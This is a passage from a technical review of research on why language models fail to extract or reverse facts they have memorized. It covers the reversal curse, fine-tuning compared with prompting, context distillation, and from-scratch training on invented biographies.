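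The pattern may also come from English text. Lin and colleagues sampled about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a person's name and found that the name was the grammatical subject in 76.9% of the valid ones. They did not train a model on text in which names are usually not the subject, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. The shortness of names does not explain the pattern, which held even when they gave the celebrities names about as long as the descriptions. It also held for invented novels, with titles replacing names and plots replacing descriptions, and for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

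Further training did not fix the problem. When the facts put the description first, training for 20 epochs instead of three left the models' multiple-choice scores at chance. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented celebrities improved the models' answers about those celebrities but hardly improved their answers about anyone else.

The results on open questions support the claim that the reverse direction fails completely, but models can recognize a reversed fact in a list of options even when they can't recall it. The list puts the name in the prompt, so the model may be checking each name in the forward direction, using the probability of the description given the name, which training did fit. Lin and colleagues go further and say that the models grasp that the person and the description are the same. The results are consistent with that claim, but forward checking could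 also explain them.

The failure on description-first facts is harder to explain by saying that a question fails when its wording differs too much from the training text. The open question and the multiple-choice question both give the description before the name, but the model succeeds only on the open question. So the order of the entities in the prompt matters, and so does the part of the prompt from which the model starts its recall.

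### Word order or the meaning of the relation

A model might also fail at reversal because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately from the effect of word order. Suppose a model has read only that A is the father of B. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B, as it did in training. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation from the training text but puts B before A.

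Zhu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to exclude any information from the web. Their training text describes groups of three invented people. In each group, two people have an inverse relation, such as father and son or husband and wife, and two have a symmetric relation, such as friend. Each person also has a job. For the main training groups, the text states every relation from both sides ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"). For another 500 groups, kept for testing, it states each relation from one side only. After training the models on all of this text, they trained them to answer questions about the main training groups but not the test groups.

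With 2,000 training groups, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that needed the inverse relation but kept the order. On questions that kept the relation but reversed the order, their accuracy peaked at about 50%. The gap between the two orders was similar for inverse and symmetric relations, which suggests that word order causes the difficulty. If the models had trouble with inverses instead, they should have no trouble with a symmetric relation such as "friend", which is its own inverse.

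The models may not have understood the inverse relations. In the test groups, each person begins at most one sentence about another person, so a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by recalling whoever comes after A, regardless of the word "son". Zhu and colleagues also tested the relations on new names by having the models complete prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Models trained on 2,000 groups scored near 0% on these prompts, despite doing so well on the stored facts.

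With 10,000 groups, each described in ten different ways, accuracy on new names rose to 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. With one description per group, it was only 13.5% and 18.7%. So these models can learn what the relation words mean, given enough varied examples. But as the number of groups grew further, the models correctly answered a smaller share of questions about the stored facts, falling below 5% at 200,000 groups. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, since adding layers helped considerably.

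A reverse score of 50% is also far above the near-zero scores in the celebrity experiments, possibly because of how the text was laid out. Zhu and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so B's name often came before A's, for instance in a sentence about B's job. The model was therefore trained to some extent to predict A after B. Once it had linked B to the right group of three, a random guess between the other two people would be right half the time.

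For the jobs, the training text used both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef". Accuracy on the two forms of the test question was almost the same, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that showing a fact in both orders largely removes the reversal problem. This is plausible, because a model that reads both orders trains directly on both probabilities, but their job questions are poor evidence for it. Both forms, "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?", give the person and ask for the job. A question that gave the job and asked for the person would rarely have had a single right answer, because thousands of people shared only 300 occupations.

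## The same facts given in the prompt and learned by fine-tuning

A model that trains on "A is B" and then can't answer a question about B might be unable to reverse facts. Putting the sentence in the prompt and asking the same question tests this. If the model now answers correctly, it can draw the inference, so its failure after fine-tuning must come from how training stored the fact or how the model retrieves it. The open-book scores on Wiki2023 already suggested this, but most of those questions only required the model to find a statement in the article. Reversals and chains of reasoning are a better test because the text never states the answer in the form the question requires.

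Berglund and colleagues tested whether four sizes of GPT-3 could reverse facts about invented celebrities when the facts were in the prompt. Each prompt contained three worked examples of the task, then a fact in one order and a question that required the reverse order. The models scored 100% in seven of the eight combinations of size and direction, and the smallest model scored 96.67% in the eighth. Models fine-tuned on the same kind of facts had scored about zero on reversed questions.

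This test was easy, however, because the prompt held only a few facts and the model could answer by finding the description and copying the name beside it.

### The whole dataset in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more closely by using the same data for both. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on each dataset, and separately put all or a large part of the dataset in the original model's prompt. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to several possible answers, without listing those answers in the question.

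On the celebrity facts, the model with the dataset in its prompt chose the right name from four almost every time. The fine-tuned model almost never did, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description, so its score partly reflects this bias. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, later addressed this by also training the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to output names at random, so that it practised producing all of them. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question.

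The other datasets in the 2025 study use nonsense words, so that nothing from pre-training could help. One consists of 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The model then has to choose "glon are less dangerous than femp" over "glon are more dangerous than femp". Again, putting the data in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because accuracy with the dataset in the prompt dropped considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

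Another dataset has 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model has to pick "All troff are yomp" from six statements relating troff and yomp. Fine-tuning raised accuracy somewhat above chance, and giving the model the same facts in the prompt raised it much further. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on associations between words, which lead to the right conclusion for only some kinds of syllogism.

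The richest dataset consists of 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles that give real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, but with nonsense words swapped in. For example, the articles might state that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), and the model then has to infer that gruds are rony. The model did moderately better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. The prompt helped very little on the hardest questions, which are about categories for which the articles give only one fact.

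### Where fine-tuning does as well or better

On this richer dataset, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think other sentences in the articles helped the model infer the answer. For example, a model not trained on "eagles are a type of bird" may still connect eagles with birds because it was trained on a sentence saying that eagles have wings. The isolated celebrity facts had no such supporting sentences, so the near-zero scores on them probably overstate how often fine-tuned models fail on real text.

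The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt also depends on the model. On some tests, including the syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

Which method works better also depends on the type of knowledge. In an exploratory test, the researchers taught models an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting worked better with few examples, but adding more barely changed its results, while fine-tuning kept improving. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) had earlier found that, with 16 examples of a language task, fine-tuning beat prompting at most model sizes. But that study taught models a task and didn't test whether they could use new facts in a different way.

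### Writing out the inferences before training

If a model can draw inferences from text in its prompt, it can write them down, and a later round of fine-tuning can train on them directly. Lampinen and colleagues turned this into a remedy with four steps:

1. For each sentence, a model writes rephrasings and reversals. Its instructions include examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
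2. With the full dataset in its prompt, the model takes one document at a time and writes out what follows from it in combination with the others.
3. The researchers split the resulting documents into single sentences, each of which becomes a separate training example.
4. They fine-tune the model on the original data and the written inferences together.

This raised reverse accuracy on the celebrity facts from near zero to about the level achieved with the dataset in the prompt. It did better than prompting with the dataset on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms, and often on the encyclopedia-style articles too. It also improved answers to rephrased questions that needed no inference.

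Splitting the documents consistently helped when they contained added inferences, but sometimes hurt when they did not. Splitting probably helped because a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text makes easy to predict. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the rephrasing from the original statement without storing anything new. Saito and colleagues found a similar problem in film articles, where the model could recite later sentences only with the help of earlier ones.

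Augmentation of this kind puts the reversed facts into the training text, so the model doesn't have to reverse them itself and doesn't learn how. Chaudhry and colleagues showed this by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented categories and adding inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who uses this remedy therefore has to apply it to every new document and anticipate the kinds of questions people will ask.

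As an alternative, they trained the model to reason before it answers. They fine-tuned it on the facts, gave it a few examples of useful reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This training also helped on the set of categories where the model had not practiced reasoning. On syllogisms, the model scored nearly as well as with the dataset in the prompt, because it could recall each fact in turn and combine them in its written reasoning.

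Reversal remained much harder. In one successful case, the question described a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model went through the celebrities it could recall, checked what each was known for and rejected those that did not fit. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so it never had to reverse a fact. But this method works only if the model produces the right name and then recalls the description correctly. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

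### Learning only what the training task needed

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the reversal curse as one case of a wider limitation. It argues that neural networks mostly lack latent learning, the psychological term for learning information that isn't needed now and using it later. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but went straight to them when they later needed them. Training a model on a text stores what it needs to predict that text, and often leaves out other uses of the same information. For example, a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" should be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the sentence is in its prompt, but usually not from its weights alone.

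Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch on artificial facts. One test was much like the from-scratch experiment of Coda-Forno and colleagues, with only a few facts missing their reverse, and some documents contained both orders together. A second test, which did not involve word order, used 4,096 codebooks, each a table mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The models learned to recite the tables and to encode messages with them, but for some codebooks the training messages never used certain entries. In both tests, the models passed every component task, including the same problems with the relevant text in the prompt, but scored close to zero when they had to rely on their weights for information they had not practised using.

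The researchers then added the relevant training document to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. This solved most of the problem on both tests. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, so the longer prompt did not cause the improvement. The models also needed training on documents that contained both a fact and a use of it. Without such documents, they scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even with the relevant document in the prompt.

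This supports the case for retrieval, but the researchers chose a document they knew was relevant, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of a real retrieval system, which is finding that document.

Fine-tuning on a prompt format can also help a model retrieve facts it has already stored. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models on artificial text that described the attributes of 256 subjects. The models knew the facts but scored near zero on prompts equivalent to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," in which they had to work out from the examples that the next word should be a country. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, they could also answer for the other half, so they had lacked only a way to retrieve the facts in the new format.

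### Moving a document from the prompt into the weights

Context distillation is meant to give a model the benefits of having a document in its prompt without supplying the document each time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a setup with two copies of the same model, a teacher with the document in its prompt and a student without it. Training adjusts the student until its predictions match the teacher's.

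Versions differ in the text the two copies must agree on. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) splits each document in two and trains the student to predict the second part as if the first were in its prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student generates responses and learns from the teacher's predictions for them.

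*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) measured how much of the gap such methods close. It used 20 scientific papers from each of two question sets, QASPER and BioASQ, and trained a separate copy of the model on questions about each paper. QASPER scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and BioASQ scores measure how high the right answer ranks in a list. Both run from 0 to 1.

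| | QASPER, Llama 3.1 8B | QASPER, Qwen3 8B | BioASQ, Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.390 | 0.302 | 0.324 | 0.276 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.373 | 0.446 | 0.373 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.486 | 0.426 |
| Paper in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.748 | 0.713 |

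The best method closed 49% to 67% of the gap between the untrained model and the model with the paper in its prompt. Simple fine-tuning on the teacher's answers closed about 40% to 55%.

On-policy distillation did worst of the methods in the table because of how it compares the two copies. Its training signal for raising the probability of a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives that token:

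signal for token a = P_student(a) × [log(P_student(a) / P_teacher(a)) − D]

where D is the overall divergence between the two sets of predictions. A new name or number starts with a tiny probability, so the student gets almost no push towards it. The student also tends to go wrong at the first unfamiliar token, after which it trains on continuations of a wrong answer. Cho and colleagues therefore let the teacher take a larger part wherever the two disagree strongly, both in choosing the next token and in setting the loss.

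*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that these methods also usually need a separate round of training for each new document, which is too slow for interactive use. It proposes training a single system in advance to convert any document into a form the model can use.

### One document in the prompt, many in the weights

The comparison might be unfair to fine-tuning, because a prompt usually holds one document or a few, while the weights have to hold all the new documents as well as what the model learned in pre-training.

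That objection is reasonable for the GPT-3 test, where the prompt contained only a few facts. It doesn't explain the later celebrity result, since Gemini scored almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt. It also doesn't explain the results on scientific papers, where each trained copy had only one paper to learn and still did much worse than a model with that paper in its prompt. Cho and colleagues trained models on 64 random codes, some of them 128 tokens long. The models recalled nearly all of the codes when trained on the correct ones with a suitable loss. So lack of space in the weights is unlikely to be the main problem.

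Both fine-tuning and prompting can work less well with more text. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models became less accurate as the number of facts grew. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only one in eight documents in the prompt, because the model got worse at using the text as the prompt grew longer.

### When each route should win

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a mathematical account of the choice. They measure the benefit of new data by how much it improves the model's predictions of test text:

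gain = log₂ [P(test text | new data) / P(test text)]

The new data can reach the model through the prompt or through fine-tuning. For both routes, they prove that

average gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Bits stored is the information about the test text that the prompt or the weights retain from the new data. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what such text generally looks like, such as its format. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible given the stored information.

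If all the new text fits in the prompt, the model has access to all of it, so fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model uses its prompt poorly. If the text is too long to fit, fine-tuning can do better by storing what the prompt leaves out. In a small model trained on regression problems, fine-tuning overtook a prompt that could hold 8 examples once there were 128 examples to learn from, and a prompt that could hold 16 once there were 256. The prompt worked better when all the examples fit.

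By this accounting, the reversal curse looks mostly like decoding loss. A model that can give the description when asked about the name has already stored information that would identify the name, so more storage would not help it. The reasoning models recovered some of this information by checking candidates one at a time.

Two of the theory's assumptions limit how far it applies to people with a set of documents. The rules for choosing a route in advance require exact values for the information in the data, which are known only for artificial problems. For real data, Chlon and Huang offer a statistical test that tries both routes on new queries until one is clearly ahead. In trials with GPT-2, the test picked the better route in 61,948 of 64,000 runs and the worse route in 4 runs.

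The other assumption is that the training examples and the test queries come from the same task. Training on articles and then asking questions about them violates this assumption, which can change whether fine-tuning or prompting does better. When GPT-2 had to predict more Shakespeare after four passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning on the passages beat putting them in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even though all four fitted in the prompt. A company that compares the two methods by how well the model predicts further pages of its manuals could likewise find that fine-tuning does better, yet get worse answers to customers' questions from the fine-tuned model.

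## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

If a chatbot correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have trained on the same question. Deleting the question from the training data would not settle the matter, because a paraphrase or translation could remain. Fine-tuning on invented facts ensures that the facts are new, but the model still retains whatever it learned from pre-training text that nobody can fully check. Training from scratch removes this remaining uncertainty, because the model starts with random weights and the experimenter knows all of its training text.

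In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on invented biographies to find out what kind of text lets a model answer questions about its contents.

### One hundred thousand invented people

The dataset contains 100,000 invented people, each with a unique full name and six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The first five are random and independent, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. The work city is the location of the employer's headquarters.

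In the basic dataset, bioS, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the order listed above. A program writes each sentence using one of about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and its fifth sentence is "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." The person's name appears only in the first sentence. For a second dataset, bioR, a Llama model wrote more natural biographies of the same people.

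The main experiment has three steps:

1. A small GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters trains on all the biographies, going through them about 540 times.
2. It then trains on six questions about each person in one half of the population, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. The test asks the same six questions about the other half. The model has read these people's biographies but has never seen a question about them.

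Before the test, the model trains on each question about 50,000 other people, so any failure is very unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question.

### Near-perfect recitation and 9.7% extraction

After the first step, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. It then answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

Most of that score comes from birth dates, which directly follow the name in the text. The model got 33% of those right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. It scored 2.3% on universities, 4.0% on majors and 1.1% on employers. It scored 13.8% on work cities, about what it would get by always answering "New York", where 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters.

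The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the accuracy as 0%, which is roughly right for facts that the model can't guess and that don't come right after the name.

More training and a larger model did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 682-million-parameter model for 1,350 passes over the biographies, and it failed in the same way. When they fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the questions, it learned the training answers almost perfectly but still could not answer questions about people outside that training set. LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, did only slightly better, so forgetting is not the main cause here either.

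The model also had enough capacity to store the facts. In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimate that models like these can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter after enough training, or roughly 250 million bits for the small model. The facts about each person take up about 48 bits, so the whole population needs about 5 million bits, plus some more for the names.

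The most likely explanation is that the model doesn't need the name to recite a biography. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so a date and a city together nearly always identify one person out of 100,000. Both appear before the employer in the biography, so the model can learn that the person born on that date in that city works at Meta without ever linking Meta to Anya Briar Forger. A later section describes probes of the trained models that support this explanation.

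### What rewording and shuffling add

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies, leaving the facts, the model and the questions the same.

| Training text for each person | All six facts | Employer | Work city |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% | 1.1% | 13.8% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% | 3.5% | 13.7% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | about 41% | 10.2% | 13.8% |
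| Five random orders of the same sentences | about 70% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% | 95.1% | 98.7% |

Five rewordings with the sentences in a fixed order helped mostly with the early facts. The employer sentence still came after the birth date and birth city, so the model could keep using them to predict the employer. Shuffling the same six sentences five ways helped much more with the later facts, because the facts before the employer sentence kept changing while the name stayed the same.

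A single shuffle made the score worse. Each person still had only one text, and the type of fact right after the name now varied from person to person, whereas before it had reliably been the birth date.

Repeating the full name in every sentence also raised accuracy, even with one biography in a fixed order, to 63.0% for universities and 50.5% for employers. But accuracy for work cities stayed at 14.1%, and five rewordings with the full name throughout raised it only to 26.8%. In all of these texts the employer comes just before the work city and determines it, so the model can learn which city goes with each company and ignore the person.

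The companion paper, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), shows that such a model can give the work city, but only after naming the employer. The model trained on five rewordings with full names answered almost perfectly when asked for the employer and then the city, but far less accurately when asked for the city first. A model can also give a full birth date correctly and still do poorly when asked for the year alone, because the year always follows the month and day in the training text.

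Allen-Zhu and Li report in a footnote, without details, that adding French translations of the biographies also raised accuracy, to about 40%. A model trained on one text per person from the more natural bioR biographies scored about 10%, so the failure isn't limited to template sentences.

Training on varied text doesn't seem to require a bigger model. In Allen-Zhu and Li's later experiments, models trained on a different version of a biography each time stored slightly more knowledge than models trained on the same version 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model given only one version wastes some of its capacity on memorizing the sentences themselves.

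Even a model trained on varied text had trouble comparing facts without first writing them down. In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and trained a model to compare two people's majors. The model could name 98% of people's majors. Yet after training on questions about 50,000 people, it chose the luckier major only 53.9% of the time, barely above chance. When it wrote down both majors before answering, it was right 99.6% of the time.

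### Training on biographies and questions together

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model on biographies and questions together from the start, instead of adding the questions afterwards. The questions again covered only half of the people. With a single biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, and 77.7% with the bioR biographies.

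The model learned in an unusual order. It first learned the answers to the training questions, which helped it memorize the biographies of the same people. It memorized the other biographies later, and its accuracy on the test questions rose last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers and uses the textbook to look up answers. Training on questions may help because a question contains only a name and a type of fact, so the model has to attach each answer to the name and can then store the facts from the other biographies in the same way.

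Question-answer pairs made up 80% of the training text in these runs, and accuracy was lower when the share was smaller. The share in ordinary pre-training data is far smaller. Still, the result suggested remedies, covered in a later section, that expose a model to questions before or during its training on documents.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison by fine-tuning three pre-trained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Training on biographies and questions together beat training on the biographies first and the questions afterwards by more than 38 points. The models learned the biographies and the training questions equally well with both methods, so they differed in how well they retrieved the facts. Mixing therefore also helps larger models that already have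 other knowledge.

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained 35-million-parameter models from scratch on 15,000 invented people, with ten phrasings of each fact. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. A model also trained on questions and answers about the same facts could complete only 18.8%, though it answered almost all of the questions. When the two formats had separate vocabularies, so that the model could not share anything between them, it could complete 51.5% of the biography facts.

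Howe and Wingate conclude that the two formats compete for limited capacity. But by the estimate of two bits per parameter, their models should have had room for far more than 15,000 people, so slow learning might be part of the reason. They also measured how well a model completes biographies, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well it answers questions about people whose questions were left out of training. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that training on questions can improve extraction while making the model worse at reciting the documents, which most people who want answers would accept.

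### Well-documented people help the others

To imitate the web's uneven coverage of people, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented people, whom they call celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people each kept a single biography, with its sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained the model on all the biographies, then trained it on questions about the celebrities only.

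The model's accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With bioR biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Varied text about some people apparently taught the model to associate facts with names in general.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They found that a model learns biographies in three stages. It first learns how common each answer is overall, then makes no visible progress for a while, and finally starts to learn facts about individuals. During the middle stage, the model builds the internal machinery to look up a fact from a name. The more people there are, the longer this stage lasts. If some people appear more often than others, the model finishes this stage sooner and can then use the same machinery for everyone.

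The benefit depends on how similar the added text is, and it was smaller when the original people's biographies had a fixed sentence order and the celebrities' did not. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead drew half of the training text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still had trouble extracting facts from the invented biographies, even though Wikipedia contains many biographies of real people. This is discouraging for anyone with a small set of unusual documents.

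### Masked training fails on longer answers

A fixed order is so harmful partly because the model predicts each word from only the text before it. BERT, an older model, learns by restoring hidden words, as BART does. It can use the text on both sides of a hidden word, so one might expect it to do better.

Allen-Zhu and Li converted their GPT-2 model into a BERT-style one and trained it for nearly twice as long, with 15% of the words selected for prediction. It did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other facts, even when trained on varied biographies or with questions mixed in.

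The trouble came from answers whose words predict one another. If the text says "Bellevue, WA" and "Bellevue" is hidden, the model can narrow down the city from "WA" without using the person's name. The month, day and year of a birth date don't predict each other, and many majors are a single word, so in these cases the model has to use the name. Relying on nearby words is the same shortcut as in the fixed-order biographies, except that the clue can now come before or after the missing word. This shortcut also helps explain why BART could restore the hidden answers in a passage and still fail questions about them.

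The test even gave the model the number of tokens in each answer, which should have made the task easier. But the result applies to one way of hiding words. Hiding whole answers, or a larger share of the text, would remove many of these clues.

### Finding a person from the facts

In bioS, the name always comes before the facts. The companion paper uses this to test reversal, which it calls inverse search, with ten kinds of question. The hardest asks for a person's full name given only a birth date, and often has no single right answer. The easiest asks only for the first name given all six facts, which almost always identify one person. As before, the models trained on these questions for half of the people and were tested on the other half.

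Accuracy was close to zero on every kind of inverse question, including the easiest. This was true for all 16 versions of the biographies, including the five reworded and shuffled ones that had given 96.6% on ordinary questions. Mixing the inverse questions into the training from the start did not help. Accuracy was still close to zero when Allen-Zhu and Li tried up to 5 million people with a practically unlimited supply of rewordings, and models about 5.5 times larger built on the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs.

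Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some facts came before the first mention of the name. For example, a text might start with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and give the name in the second sentence or at the end. They point out that a question about such a text no longer tests reversal, because the question and the training text now follow the same order.

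Having a person's name appear after the facts about them is not enough to teach a model to name the person from those facts. In one version that failed, every sentence began with the person's full name, and the sentences were in random order. From the second sentence on, the name followed facts about the person, yet the model still could not name anyone. This is probably because it could copy the name from the first sentence during training and never had to work it out from the facts.

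Varied text fixes the extraction failure but not the reversal failure. Rewording and shuffling the text raises P(fact | name) under many prompts, but it doesn't raise P(name | fact) if the name still comes first.

The two failures also differ in whether examples help with new cases. Training on varied biographies of some people let models extract facts about others. But in experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Coda-Forno and colleagues, showing models some facts in both orders did not help them reverse the rest.

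### Later experiments from scratch

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the finding about varied text. Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on a newly generated biography each time a person appeared in training. They tested it on sentence templates it had never seen used for that person, and found that random sentence order was crucial and some rewording was also necessary. Their model completed sentences rather than answering questions, so the two studies reached similar conclusions with different tests.

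*Facts in Stats* (2025) studied the problem in a one-layer model trained on artificial sequences. When the training data had little variety, the model learned to recall facts in the templates it had seen but not necessarily in new ones. The same model recalled facts perfectly in new templates when trained on varied data, so its earlier failures came from the uniform data rather than a lack of ability.

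Another result suggests that the high score for birth dates in the original experiment came from their place in the text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), small models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies recalled birth dates less accurately than other facts. A full date has far more possible values than a university or a major, so birth dates should be harder to recall if their position gives no advantage.

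By 2026, some researchers were varying the training biographies from the start. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) generates a new biography with shuffled sentences for every exposure. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) trains on all 24 possible orders of four statements about each person, so that the order gives no clues. Both papers assume the earlier finding and don't retest it.

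Zucchet and colleagues also trained an already trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the initial loss.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments give the clearest evidence about what causes the failure, because only the training text changes from one run to the next. They are less informative about how often the failure occurs in practice. The facts are random, like those about the invented celebrities in the fine-tuning experiments, and a model trained only on biographies has no other knowledge to connect them to.

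The pattern also appears in larger pre-trained models. The Llama 3 models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned had the most trouble with the last fact in a biography, but the larger of them still got most employers right, compared with 1.1% for the small model here. The tests were not identical, but scale and pre-training seem to make the failure less severe.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) challenges the stronger claim that no amount of fine-tuning can make memorized text extractable. In its experiments, pre-trained models, including Llama-2 7B, first memorized facts by rote with an artificial token in place of an ordinary prompt. For each type of relation, they then trained on 50 of the memorized facts with a single ordinary prompt. After this, the models could retrieve other memorized facts of the same type, even through prompts they had not trained on. Training on the invented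 biographies failed where the model had other clues. This method may have worked because its short training texts contain no earlier sentences to rely on, so the model has to link the two entities directly.

Allen-Zhu and Li's later work suggests that clean biographies can also make learning look too easy. When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant, their models stored about one-twentieth as much about people who appeared 100 times in training. Models trained on the real web may therefore never memorize rare facts, whereas these experiments start with a model that has memorized the text and test only whether it can extract the facts.

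For the strongest models, extraction appears to be a larger problem than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95–98% of the facts it tested but can't directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models reason before answering, they still miss 11–12%.

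## The reversal gap in deployed models

Chatbot users mostly ask about real people and events, not invented ones. In 2023, researchers began testing whether GPT-4, without fine-tuning, also had trouble reversing facts it had learned from the web.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent in each pair, and it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

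A figure caption in the same paper gives the second score as 28%, not 33%. The 33% counts a pair as a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten tries. The 28% is probably the average success rate for a single try, since the caption describes the GPT-3.5 score that way. The researchers asked ten times because the prompt was "Name a child of" followed by the parent's name, so a model could correctly name a sibling of the celebrity instead.

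GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why the parent test is weaker evidence

Berglund and colleagues wrote the training text for their fine-tuning experiments, so they knew which order each fact appeared in, but they don't know what GPT-4 trained on. They suspect that the web has fewer sentences that put the parent before the celebrity than the reverse, but they couldn't check this, and they call their conclusions tentative.

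The two people in each pair also differ in fame. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name may appear only a few times in the training data, and other parents share their names with many people. GPT-4 might therefore fail because it can't identify the parent from the name, whatever the order of the training text. The paper doesn't separate this explanation from the reversal curse.

The researchers also widened the gap by keeping only the pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent, so its score in that direction on those pairs is 100% by construction. If GPT-4 had an independent 79% chance of success in each direction, it would still score 100% one way and 79% the other on those pairs. That 79% is far above the observed 33%, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. But a list of celebrities' parents whom GPT-4 can name probably favors facts that the web states with the celebrity first. The results for GPT-3.5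 and Llama-1 do little to rule this out, because the researchers tested those models on the same list.

Berglund and colleagues answered one objection, that the gap comes from models refusing to answer. Chat models sometimes decline to discuss private individuals, and the prompt told GPT-4 to say "I don't know" if it had no answer. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-1 models also showed the gap, and they were base models, which have had only pre-training and no training to refuse.

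### Lines of text in reverse

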